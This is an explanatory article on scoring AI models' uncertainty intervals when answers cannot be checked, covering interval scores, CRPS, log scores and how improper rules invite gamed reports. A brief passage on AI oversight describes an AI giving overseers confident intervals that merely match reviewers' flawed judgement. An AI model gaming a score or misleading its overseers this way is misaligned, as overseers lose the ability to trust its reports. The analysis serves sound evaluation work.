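# Eliciting and Scoring Uncertainty Intervals from AI Models When Answers Cannot Be Checked

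## What an uncertainty interval claims, and what it means for an answer to be uncheckable

An uncertainty interval is a range of values and a probability that the true value lies inside it. Weather forecasters and epidemiologists have used such intervals for years, and people now ask AI models for them too, because a single number doesn't show how far off it might be.

Suppose a language model rates a research paper 65 out of 100 and, when asked for a range, says it is 90% sure the paper's rating lies between 55 and 75. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly puts intervals around the quality scores that language models give to texts, and uses the width of each interval to measure uncertainty. If the range were for tomorrow's temperature, we could check it against a thermometer the next day. But no instrument measures the quality of a paper, so nobody can directly check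 whether the model's range was a good one, let alone reward the model for giving an honest one.

### The vocabulary

A prediction interval is a range with a stated probability that the value lies inside it. That probability is the nominal level, written 1 − α, so a 90% interval has α = 0.1. Most intervals in use are central. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) defines a central interval by two quantiles of the forecast, α/2 and 1 − α/2. If a model gives a central 90% interval of 55 to 75 for a paper's rating, it puts a 5% chance on a rating below 55 and a 5% chance on one above 75.

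Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the value. Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for 200 papers. If 180 of the intervals contain the value, coverage is 90%, which matches the nominal level, so the intervals are calibrated. If only 140 contain it, coverage is 70%. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (Bosse, Gruson and colleagues, 2022) calls such intervals overconfident. If 198 contain it, the intervals are underconfident, meaning they are wider than they need to be.

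A narrower interval is sharper, so an interval from 55 to 75 is sharper than one from 45 to 85, whatever the value turns out to be. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts alone. We can therefore measure sharpness, but not calibration, without knowing any of the answers.

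A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. Suppose a forecaster believes that a paper has a 70% chance of acceptance, and the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for acceptance, 0 for rejection). This rule is proper. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, for example, while reporting 0.9 gives 0.25. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference, the rule is not proper, because reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 1.0 gives only 0.30, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating. Proper scoring rules also exist for intervals.

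### One interval has no calibration, and calibration is not skill

Suppose a value for the paper does turn up, and it is 71. The interval contains it, but that does not show the interval is calibrated, because coverage over one case can only be 0% or 100%. A value of 80 would fall outside the interval, but it would not refute the model either, since a 90% interval should miss one time in ten. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) attributes the same problem to the fact that single events do not repeat. Alice will either die within the next year or not, and nobody can rerun the year to count how often she does.

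The usual solution is to compare a long run of forecasts with what happened. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) takes this approach, which doesn't require assuming a "true probability" behind each event but does require many cases. If misses are independent, coverage measured on 20 calibrated 90% intervals has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 points on 100 intervals and 1 point on 1,000. Twenty intervals are therefore too few to distinguish a model with 90% coverage from one with 80%.

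Whether forecasts look calibrated also depends on which cases are checked. Dawid imagines a place where it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every evening regardless of conditions. He is calibrated overall. But if it rains every second day, checking only the odd days shows that he is miscalibrated on them, because it rains on all of them or none. Similarly, a model's 90% intervals for paper ratings could cover 98% of theoretical papers and 82% of experimental ones, and still look calibrated on an even mixture of both.

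Even a calibrated forecaster may know very little. Gneiting and colleagues ran a simulation in which a computer first drew a number to stand for the current state of the weather, then drew an observation scattered around that number, 10,000 times over. An ideal forecaster knew the state and used it. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same forecast every time, spread widely enough to fit the long-run record. Two others knew the state but distorted their forecasts in different ways. The coverage of their 90% intervals was almost identical:

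| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Distorted, first kind ("unfocused") | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Distorted, second kind ("Hamill's") | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The coverage column doesn't distinguish the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, but the climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider. Similarly, if nine in ten papers in the pile score between 30 and 85, a model could give that range for every paper and be perfectly calibrated without reading any of them. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Proper scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness in one number.

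### A range of ratings is not a range of probabilities

The model might also say that the paper's chance of acceptance is between 50% and 70%. Coverage, in the sense above, has no meaning for this range. A rating of 71 can fall inside an interval of 55 to 75, but the conference will either accept or reject the paper, and neither outcome can fall between 50% and 70%.

A range of probabilities expresses doubt about the probability itself. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) elicited such ranges by asking language models for the smallest plausible probability and the largest defensible one. Ranges are useful because a wide one can indicate ignorance. If limited to one number, a model would give 50% both when it has good reason to treat two answers as equally likely and when it has no information about either.

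Scoring a range of probabilities is much harder. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, use a 50% to 70% chance of rain to show what ordinary proper scoring rules leave out. A forecaster with that belief cannot rank a report of 0.5 against a report of 0.6. Under the squared penalty, 0.5 does better if the chance of rain is really 50% (0.25 against 0.26) and worse if it is 70% (0.25 against 0.22). Earlier theorists had proved that no fixed scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for such forecasts. Singh and colleagues avoid this limit by involving the person who will use the forecast. That person announces only the odds with which various methods, such as averaging or taking the worst case, will reduce the range to a decision, and the forecaster's score is randomised. A range of ratings can be scored without any of this, provided that somebody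 eventually supplies a rating.

### When the answer is missing

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and sorts the situations by who can observe the truth and when. For intervals, it also helps to ask whether there is a true value for the interval to contain.

Some questions plainly have an answer, but checking it takes time or money. The number of times other researchers will cite a paper in the next five years can't be known yet, but a forecast of it can be scored with a proper scoring rule once the five years have passed. With a horizon of fifty years, the people who wanted the count may not live to see it. Other answers require money, such as the effect size a second laboratory would find if it repeated the paper's main experiment. Anyone willing to pay for the repeat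 can find out. Lehmann points out that nobody has to pay every time, because telling the truth remains the best policy as long as a report has some chance of being scored with a proper rule.

Noise in the recorded answers is harder to deal with. One of Lehmann's examples is a drug trial in which participants report whether they drank alcohol. If they are asked how much they drank, a true amount exists for each of them, but the investigators see only the reported amount. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its error about the true amount has a standard deviation of 3 units, while the reports add an independent error with a standard deviation of 4. The model's 90% intervals for the amount drunk will then contain only about 68% of the reported amounts. A scorer who treated the reports as the truth would wrongly conclude that the model was badly overconfident.

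A matter of opinion may have no single correct value. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks such as rating whether a comment is toxic, where the answer can depend on cultural context and more than one rating may be correct. It separates differences of interpretation from lapses of attention, and both from the distortion caused by making raters pick one option when they find several reasonable. Only the lapses are noise in the drug trial's sense. There is still a distribution of ratings across a named group of people, which a survey could measure. On a toxicity task with five commercial models as candidate judges, the usual check against a single "correct" label selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several correct labels.

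The last kind of uncheckable answer concerns the results of actions that nobody took. For example, after a government raises a tax, an adviser might give a 90% interval for what unemployment would have been without the rise. Lehmann notes that policy-makers are unlikely ever to get evidence on the option they rejected. Some statisticians treat the true value as a definite number that is missing, while others deny that any such number exists. Where many similar cases are available, a randomised trial can at least estimate the average difference that an action makes, but this isn't possible for a single national tax rise.

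### What the interval from 55 to 75 is about

"The paper's rating" could mean the score one reviewer would give, the average over a panel, or the true quality of the work. The right width for an interval differs a lot among the three.

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Later chairs repeated the experiment in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that rerunning the review would again have changed about half the list of accepted papers.

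The 2014 chairs, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to some 6,000 review scores on a ten-point scale and split each into three parts:

score = shared quality + reviewer's offset + reviewer's personal opinion of this paper

The shared part is what all reviewers of the paper have in common, and the offset is a reviewer's general leniency or severity. The three parts had variances of 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. If we multiply the scores by ten to get a scale like the example's, and assume that the distributions are normal and the model knows the shared part exactly, one reviewer's score still varies around the shared part with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Averaging over four reviewers halves that standard deviation. The last column of the table adds some ignorance on the model's side.

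| What the 90% interval is for | Width if the model knows the shared part | Width if the model's error there has a standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's score | 40 | 44 |
| Average of four reviewers | 20 | 26 |
| The shared part itself | 0 | 16 |

So whether the interval from 55 to 75 is overconfident or underconfident depends on which quantity it describes, and the user's question didn't specify that. If the model is extremely good, the interval is about the right width for the average of four reviewers. It is far too narrow for one reviewer's score, which it would contain about 58% of the time at best. It could be too wide for the shared part.

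These widths come from a single conference in 2014, but there is little reason to expect narrower ones today. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that when one reviewer slot ranked one conference paper above another, an independent slot gave the same ranking 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

An interval for a reviewer's score also has to specify whose score it is, because the same score means different things in different fields. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,289 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Among papers with an average score near 5.0, the acceptance rate was 52.6% in the five most favoured topics and 6.6% in the five least favoured, though this does not show which papers were better. Those are the extremes, and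 the typical gap between two topics in 2026 was about 6 percentage points. The gap is wider still if the reviewer may be an AI model. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found average ratings of 7.3 from a reviewer built on GPT, 6.1 from one built on Claude and 4.3 from humans. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and at only 0.15 with the human ones.

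True quality differs from the part of the score that reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees which both chose papers by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly and be wrong. They also counted citations seven years later and found no significant correlation with review scores among 414 accepted papers (0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05). Citations are a poor measure of quality, so this result does not show that the reviewers were wrong. But an interval for true quality, if there is such a thing, must allow for the chance that reviewers are collectively mistaken, and adding reviewers does not reduce that uncertainty.

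This case matters most for AI oversight. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks without clear evaluation criteria "fuzzy" and argues that AI safety research contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If an AI gives an overseer such research with a narrow interval that matches what human reviewers would say, the overseer may have learned only that the reviewers would agree with the AI.

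## How interval scoring rules work

If a forecaster paid only for misses, it would give ranges wide enough to contain anything. If it paid only for width, it would give single points. The interval score charges for both. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the value falls outside the interval)

and lower is better. For a 90% interval α is 0.1, so each point of distance outside costs 20. The model that gave 55 to 75 for a paper's rating pays 20 for the width whatever happens. If the rating turns out to be 71, it pays nothing more. If the rating is 80, it pays 20 + 20 × 5 = 120. A more cautious model that gave 45 to 85 pays 40 in both cases. The two models tie at a rating of 76, only one point outside the narrower interval.

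*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gave the rule its present name and traced it to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). Winkler treated the two ends of an interval as an underestimate and an overestimate of the value, each with its own penalty, and asked which interval would minimise the expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery negated the score so that higher is better, but most later work treats lower as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

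### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Consider a forecaster deciding whether to raise the upper end of a 90% interval from 75 to 76. The extra point of width costs 1 for certain. In return, if the value lies above the interval, the miss is one point shorter and the forecaster saves 20. If it thinks there is a 10% chance of a value above 75, the expected saving is about 2, so it should raise the end. If it thinks the chance is 2%, the expected saving is at most 0.4, so it shouldn't. In general, the derivative of the expected score with respect to the upper end u is

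1 − (2/α) × P(y > u)

where y is the value. This is zero when P(y > u) = α/2. Below that point the derivative is negative, so raising u helps, and above it the derivative is positive, so raising u hurts. The best upper end therefore leaves a probability of exactly α/2 above it, which is 5% for a 90% interval.

Raising the lower end l narrows the interval but enlarges any miss below it, so the derivative of the expected penalty with respect to l is −1 + (2/α) × P(y < l). This is zero when the probability below l is α/2, which gives the best lower end. The forecaster does best by reporting its true central interval, and the argument doesn't assume any particular shape for its beliefs.

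The table shows how much a model's expected score worsens when it reports an interval other than its honest one. The model's belief about the rating is a normal distribution centred on 65 with a standard deviation of 6.1, so its honest 90% interval is 55 to 75.

| Reported interval | Chance of containing the value | Width | Expected charge for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 59% | 10 | 28.1 | 38.1 |
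| 55 to 75 | 90% | 20 | 5.1 | 25.1 |
| 50 to 80 | 98.6% | 30 | 0.5 | 30.5 |
| 45 to 85 | 99.9% | 40 | 0.0 | 40.0 |

An interval 10 points too narrow scores 13 worse than the honest one, while one 10 points too wide scores about 5 worse. A forecaster that is unsure how uncertain it is should therefore lean towards the wider interval.

Rice, Lumley and Szpiro (2008), in *Trading Bias for Precision*, interpret the same formula as a trade-off between width and misses. Multiplied by α/2, the interval score becomes α times half the width, plus the distance by which the interval misses the true value. For a 90% interval (α = 0.1), a forecaster should add one unit of half-width only if it reduces the expected miss by at least 0.1 units. Choosing between a 90% and a 99% interval therefore means deciding how heavily to penalize misses relative to width.

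A rule that imposes the same fine for every miss, however large, does not correspond to a fixed nominal level. Rice and colleagues point out that the best report under such a rule is the set of values whose probability density exceeds a threshold, and that the threshold depends on the size of the fine. For the forecaster in the table, a fine of 59 points makes a 90% interval optimal. With the same fine, a 75% interval would be optimal if the forecaster's standard deviation were twice as large, and a single point would be optimal if it were 24 points. A fixed fine also treats a miss by one point like a miss by fifty, which Rice and colleagues find implausible in science, where getting closer to the truth is usually worth something.

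The interval score also detects a fault that coverage and average width do not. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series in which some steps were much harder to predict than others, and scored 100,000 intervals at the 95% level from each of three methods. The first used the true distribution of the next value at each step. The second gave the same interval every time. The third used a formula that earlier statisticians had derived to minimize average width while keeping 95% coverage.

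| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third method has correct coverage and the narrowest intervals, but it scores worse than the first. It saves width by shrinking its interval to a single point at the steps where the next value is most uncertain, and it misses by large amounts at those steps. A model rating papers could do the same by giving single numbers for the few papers it finds hardest and slightly generous ranges for the rest.

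### From one interval to a whole distribution

Each end of a central interval is a quantile and can have a score of its own. The quantile at level τ is the value that the forecaster thinks has a probability τ of not being exceeded. If the forecaster reports q and the value is y, then

quantile loss = 2τ × (y − q) if y is above q

quantile loss = 2(1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

People also call this the pinball loss, often leaving out the factor of 2. For τ = 0.95, each point by which the value exceeds q adds 1.9 to the loss, and each point by which it falls short adds 0.1. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the value is 19 times as likely to lie below q as above it. For τ = 0.5, the loss is the ordinary absolute error, so a forecaster minimises its expected absolute error by reporting its median.

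The interval score is the sum of the quantile losses at the interval's two ends, divided by α. For an interval of 55 to 75 and a rating of 80, the loss is 1.9 × 5 = 9.5 at the upper end and 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 at the lower end. The sum is 12, and dividing by α = 0.1 gives 120, as before.

One interval says little about the shape of a belief, so forecasters often give several, along with a median m. Bracher and colleagues combine them in the weighted interval score. With K intervals at levels 1 − α₁ to 1 − α_K,

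WIS = [½ × |y − m| + (α₁/2) × IS₁ + … + (α_K/2) × IS_K] / (K + ½)

where IS₁ to IS_K are the interval scores. The score is proper for any set of weights that are not negative. The usual choice, α/2, cancels the multiplier 2/α, so that a miss costs one point per point of distance at every level. Without it, a 98% interval, with a multiplier of 100, would swamp a 50% interval, with a multiplier of 4. With these weights the WIS also equals the plain average of the quantile losses at the median and all the interval ends.

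Suppose the model gives a median of 65 and a 50% interval of 61 to 69 in addition to its 90% interval. If the rating is 80, the absolute error is 15, the 50% interval scores 8 + 4 × 11 = 52, and the 90% interval scores 120. The WIS is (7.5 + 13 + 6) / 2.5 = 10.6, in the same units as the rating. The single number 65 would have scored 15, its absolute error, because all the quantiles of a single-number forecast are equal.

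The WIS splits into three parts. One comes from the widths of the intervals, one from values below the forecast (overprediction) and one from values above it (underprediction), with the error of the median counted in whichever of the last two applies. For the same forecast:

| Rating | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 65 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
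| 71 | 1.2 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 1.2 | 0 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

At most one of the two penalties is above zero on a single question, so averages over many questions are more informative. If the underprediction penalty is consistently much larger than the overprediction penalty, the forecaster is aiming too low. A large width part with small penalties suggests that the intervals are wider than necessary. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models that scored 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points, and found that their interval widths were similar and the difference came from the penalties. The better-scoring model's 80% intervals contained every observation and the other's contained 88%, so coverage alone would have favored the worse-scoring model, whose coverage was closer to 80%.

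As the number of evenly spaced intervals grows, the WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. This applies to a whole predicted distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the value is at most x, and 1{x ≥ y} equals 1 if the value was at most x and 0 otherwise. For every possible threshold x, the formula applies the squared penalty for probabilities to the yes-or-no question "is the value at most x?", then adds up the results. In the running example, the model puts a probability of about 0.79 on a rating of at most 70. If the rating is 80, the answer at that threshold is no, and the penalty is 0.79², or about 0.62.

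The CRPS also equals the average quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1, which is why the WIS approximates it. For the model's normal distribution, the CRPS is 3.6 at a rating of 71 and 11.6 at a rating of 80, compared with 3.2 and 10.6 for the WIS with only two intervals. Bracher and colleagues found that the two scores agreed almost perfectly across 26 influenza models when the WIS used eleven intervals.

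In a third version of the formula, the CRPS is the average distance between a random draw from the forecast and the true value, minus half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast. This version suits forecasts that come as samples, because you can estimate the score from many of a model's guesses without writing down the forecast's distribution.

### The logarithmic score and a disagreement about 190

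The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the value that occurred, or of the probability density if the quantity is continuous. Higher scores are better. The score is proper, but it is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the actual value and not on whether the forecaster put the rest of the probability close to that value or far from it.

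Bracher and colleagues illustrate this with two forecasts of a count. Forecast F has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31. Forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27. The actual count is 190, far above both forecasts.

| | Log score (higher is better) | WIS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast F | −9.37 | 105.3 |
| Forecast G | −9.69 | 88.9 |

The WIS figures come from *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022), which fixed small errors in the original example without changing the ranking. F has the better log score because it is more spread out and so assigned the observed count a higher probability, about 1 in 11,700 compared with about 1 in 16,200 for G. G has the better WIS because its quantiles lie closer to 190.

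If the count is the number of hospital beds needed on a certain day, G seems more useful. A hospital that prepared for the pessimistic case, the 95% quantile, would have been less short of beds under G (128 beds) than under F (118). Winkler later argued that local rules can suit inference, where one wants to know which hypothesis made the data more likely, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many decisions. Bracher and colleagues mostly favour sensitivity to distance for epidemics, but they accept that the log score may be better where a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

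The difference also affects how wide forecasts should be. Under any proper rule, a forecaster that knows the right distribution gets its best expected score by reporting it. Real forecasting systems are only approximately right, and the width that scores best can then depend on the rule. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure forecasts, each made by running a weather model five times from different starting conditions. The runs varied too little, with a typical error 1.55 times the typical spread. They turned each set of runs into a normal distribution and multiplied every spread by the same factor. The factor that gave the best average score was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the log score. The log penalty for a normal forecast grows with the square of the distance from the forecast's center to the outcome, so a few very large misses can justify making every forecast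 much wider.

The log score has practical drawbacks too. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that happens, its score is minus infinity. The organisers of an American influenza forecasting challenge cut scores off at −10 to avoid this, but the cut-off makes the rule improper. The log score also cannot be computed from intervals alone. An analyst might interpolate a density within the reported quantiles, but not beyond the outermost interval. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster covering more than fifty places a week will see about one value a week fall outside its 98% intervals. The CRPS, by contrast, can be lenient towards extreme misses, as Bosse and colleagues note in their guide to scoring software.

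### Which questions dominate the average

An interval score is in the same units as the quantity being estimated. Converting an answer from metres to centimetres multiplies its score by 100, and putting a reviewer's rating on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100 divides the interval score by 10. An average over different questions therefore depends on the units used for each one.

Even an ideal forecaster gets higher (worse) scores on more uncertain quantities. If its belief is normal with standard deviation σ, its expected CRPS is about 0.56σ and its expected score for a 90% interval is about 4.1σ. For example, if a model's belief has a standard deviation of 6 for a paper's rating and 60 for the paper's citations over five years, the expected interval scores are about 25 and 248. Improving the citation score by 10% would then lower the average as much as a perfect answer to the rating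 question.

For positive quantities, a common remedy is to take logarithms of both the interval and the value before scoring. An interval of 100 to 400 then has the same width as one of 1,000 to 4,000, since both span a factor of four. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the resulting score approximates a relative error, and that the transformation corrects an imbalance in scoring forecasts of exponential growth. If a forecaster gets an epidemic's weekly growth rate wrong by 0.2, the absolute error after four weeks is only 45% as large when the guess is too low as when it is too high. On the log scale, the two errors are equal.

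Bosse and colleagues compared scores on raw, log and square-root scales using COVID-19 forecasts for 32 European locations. On the raw scale, scores grew almost in proportion to the predicted count. On the log scale, the expected scores for predicted counts of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of only about two. On the square-root scale, they differed by a factor of more than ten. Model rankings for single forecasts were mostly the same on the raw and log scales, but rankings based on average scores changed considerably because different places and dates contributed most to the averages.

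Equal weight isn't always desirable. Bracher and colleagues argue that a score should treat predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur as a worse failure than predicting 2 when 4 occur. That is a good reason to use raw counts when all the answers are deaths, but it doesn't apply when an AI model answers questions about citations, ratings and prices, because an error of ten citations and an error of ten dollars have no common unit.

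None of these choices changes what an honest forecaster should report. The logarithm of a 95% quantile is the 95% quantile of the logarithm, so the best interval stays the same. Gneiting and Raftery proved that quantile scores remain proper under any increasing transformation of the quantity. But the quantity must be transformed before scoring. Bosse and colleagues simulated taking logarithms of the finished scores instead, and overconfident models scored best. Dividing a score by the later observed value can also make it improper, but dividing by something known in advance, such as a country's population, does not. Dividing average scores by those of a baseline forecaster is technically improper too, though Bosse and colleagues describe it as established practice that causes few problems.

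Because zero has no logarithm, forecasters usually add a small constant to every number before taking logs, and the choice of constant affects the weights. With a constant of 0.001, the smallest places in the European data had the most influence on the average, while a very large constant restored the weighting of the raw scale. As a rule of thumb, the constant has little effect on values more than five times its size.

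Answers to estimation questions can differ widely in scale. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked language models questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³) and how many newtons of force act on a tennis serve (about 10³). On the raw scale, the pennies question would have around ten billion times the weight of the newtons question. The models instead answered in powers of ten, so one point of width means a factor of ten. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 28 with its 90% intervals, 56 at 95% and 238 at 99%. Most of that increase comes from the multiplier on misses, which rises from 20 to 40 to 200, while the share of misses stayed around 40%. Interval scores at different nominal levels therefore shouldn't be compared directly.

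A rating from 0 to 100 avoids the largest imbalances. The interval from 0 to 100 always receives a penalty of exactly 100, and no 90% interval on the scale can receive more than 2,000, the penalty for giving the single point 0 when the rating is 100. Some questions still count for more than others. If a paper's rating is the percentage of reviewers who would accept it, the percentage in a sample of reviewers varies more than twice as much around 50 as around 5, so papers in the middle of the scale dominate the average penalty. Scoring the logarithm of the odds could stretch the ends of the scale, which would help distinguish excellent papers from very good ones. Moving from 98 to 99 would then count about as much as moving from 50 to 67. But 0 and 100 would become infinite, which causes the same problem as the logarithm of zero.

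The log score avoids all of this when the aim is to compare forecasters. Changing the scale adds the same amount to everyone's log score on a question, so the differences between forecasters stay the same.

### Scores that people can learn from

People can also use interval scores to practice calibration. Garrabrant (2018), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, presented the rule on the forum LessWrong as a way to make this practice more fun. His version for 90% intervals is the interval score with its sign reversed, −S − 20·D, where S is the size of the interval and D is the distance from the interval to the true value. He recommended measuring both on a log scale, because otherwise the lower end hardly matters for quantities that span orders of magnitude. For example, changing an interval from 10 to 1,000 into one from 1 to 1,000 increases its width by less than 1% on the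 raw scale but by 50% on the log scale.

One reader tried the rule on the price of a Canadian stamp. He gave a range of 70 to 100 cents, and the answer was 85. He scored −30 and said he didn't know how to interpret that. Another commenter suggested a scale that is linear within ten units of a chosen origin and logarithmic beyond it. For dates, the origin would be the present year.

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) reports similar confusion in tests of an app for practising predictions. Users expected a positive score when the answer fell inside their interval and a negative one when it fell outside, but no constant added to the interval score can guarantee this. They expected more points for an answer in the middle of the interval than for one at its edge, but the interval score gives both the same score. They also thought that an extremely wide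 interval, which amounts to admitting ignorance, should earn about zero, but the interval score penalises it heavily. One terrible guess could also wipe out the results of a long session.

Greenberg designed a "Distance" rule for questions where the order of magnitude is obvious, and a logarithmic version for questions where it isn't. Both give at most 10 points, for a very narrow interval centred on the answer, and almost none when the answer is at the edge of the interval. An answer outside the interval loses points in proportion to its distance from the interval, down to a floor of about −57. With his settings, an interval of 55 to 75 would earn 8.3 points if the answer were 65, 5.5 if it were 71 and 0.6 if it were 75, and would lose 0.9 if it were 80.

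These numbers are easier to read than a score of 120, and Greenberg speculates that quick, intuitive feedback helps people learn faster. He doesn't report testing whether people become better calibrated with his rules than with a proper one. There is reason to doubt that they do, because he knowingly gave up properness. On a scale of 0 to 100, the Distance rule penalizes wide intervals so lightly that a forecaster with a normally distributed belief and an honest 90% interval of 55 to 75 would score highest on average by reporting about 48 to 82, a range it is more than 99% sure contains the answer.

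## How each scoring rule can be gamed

A forecaster can sometimes get a better score by reporting something it doesn't believe, even when everyone eventually learns the true value. Greenberg's practice rule, which favours intervals that are too wide, is a mild example. Cruder rules are much easier to exploit. Even a proper rule can stop rewarding honest reports if somebody caps the scores, uses them to award a prize or lets forecasters choose their questions.

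### Coverage alone

The simplest way to grade intervals is to count how many contain the true value. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022), a survey of forecasting methods, lists this "coverage score" among the popular metrics. A model that has to show 90% coverage on ten questions can game this score by giving an unlimited range on nine and a single point, almost certain to be wrong, on the tenth. Its coverage is then 90%, even though its answers are useless.

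Giving the widest possible range on nine questions and a single best guess on the tenth does badly under the interval score. Suppose the questions ask for paper ratings from 0 to 100, and the model's belief about each rating has a standard deviation of 6.1, as in the earlier example. Each of the nine wide ranges receives a penalty of 100, and the single guess receives about 97 on average. The average penalty across the ten papers is therefore about 100, compared with 25 for honest intervals on all ten.

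Coverage is still worth checking separately, because a good score doesn't guarantee it. *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) compares two experts predicting a quantity that is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. One spreads belief evenly over 0 to 70 and the other over 30 to 70. The quantity falls outside the first expert's range 30% of the time and outside the second's 60% of the time. Yet both have an expected CRPS of 19.7, because the second expert's extra sharpness exactly offsets the extra overconfidence. The correct forecast would score a better 16.7, so neither expert gains by being wrong, but the difference in coverage matters to anyone relying on their intervals.

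Cooke also shows why the organiser has to fix the nominal level. For the same quantity, an honest 90% interval runs from 5 to 95 and has an expected penalty of 95. The expected penalty is 90 for an honest 80% interval and 51 for an honest 2% interval, which runs from 49 to 51. The forecaster can therefore nearly halve its expected penalty, with no extra knowledge, by choosing a 2% level instead of 90%. It can also do better than the honest 90% interval by giving the single number 50 and falsely labelling it a 40% interval, for an expected penalty of 83. If the rules require 90% intervals, the same number has an expected penalty of 500.

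### Tolerance bands in flu forecasting

People who find exact scoring too strict often give full credit for answers that are close enough. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did this in FluSight, its influenza forecasting contest. Each week, teams assigned probabilities to possible values of the percentage of outpatient visits due to flu-like illness, in bins 0.1 percentage points wide. They also assigned probabilities to the weeks in which the season might start and peak. Through the 2018–19 season, the organisers used a "multibin" logarithmic score:

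multibin score = log(probability of the observed bin + probability of its neighbours)

The neighbours were the five bins on either side for percentages and one week on either side for timing. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero.

In a 2019 letter and in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (2021), Bracher showed that this score rewards false certainty. Suppose a forecaster thinks the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with a probability of one third each. If it reports this honestly and the peak comes in week 4, all of its probability lies within the band, so it scores log(1) = 0. If the peak comes in week 3 or 5, only two thirds lies within the band, so it scores log(2/3) = −0.405. Its expected score is therefore −0.270. If it instead claims to be certain of week 4, it scores 0 in all three cases, which beats the honest report whenever the peak comes in week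 3 or 5.

Bracher explains the problem by showing that the multibin score equals the ordinary log score of a blurred forecast, plus a constant. Blurring shares the probability of each outcome equally among that outcome and its neighbours. Since the ordinary log score is proper, a forecaster does best when its blurred forecast matches its belief. It therefore has an incentive to report a forecast sharper than its belief, because the blurring will spread it out.

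The report with the highest expected score can differ greatly from what the forecaster believes. Suppose the forecaster gives week 4 a probability of one third and weeks 2, 3, 5 and 6 one sixth each. Its best report puts half the probability on week 3, half on week 5 and none on week 4, the week it considers most likely. This raises its expected score to −0.462, from −0.637 for reporting its true beliefs.

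Bracher then applied the trick to real forecasts that a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016–17 season. He altered each forecast to maximise its expected score, treating the original as the team's true belief, and scored both versions against what happened. The average score for one-week-ahead forecasts rose from −0.30 to −0.19, equivalent to raising the typical probability inside the band from 74% to 83%. Scores on the other six targets improved by 0.03 to 0.07. The altered one-week-ahead forecasts were spikes separated by gaps, and Bracher thought they were unlikely to help health experts.

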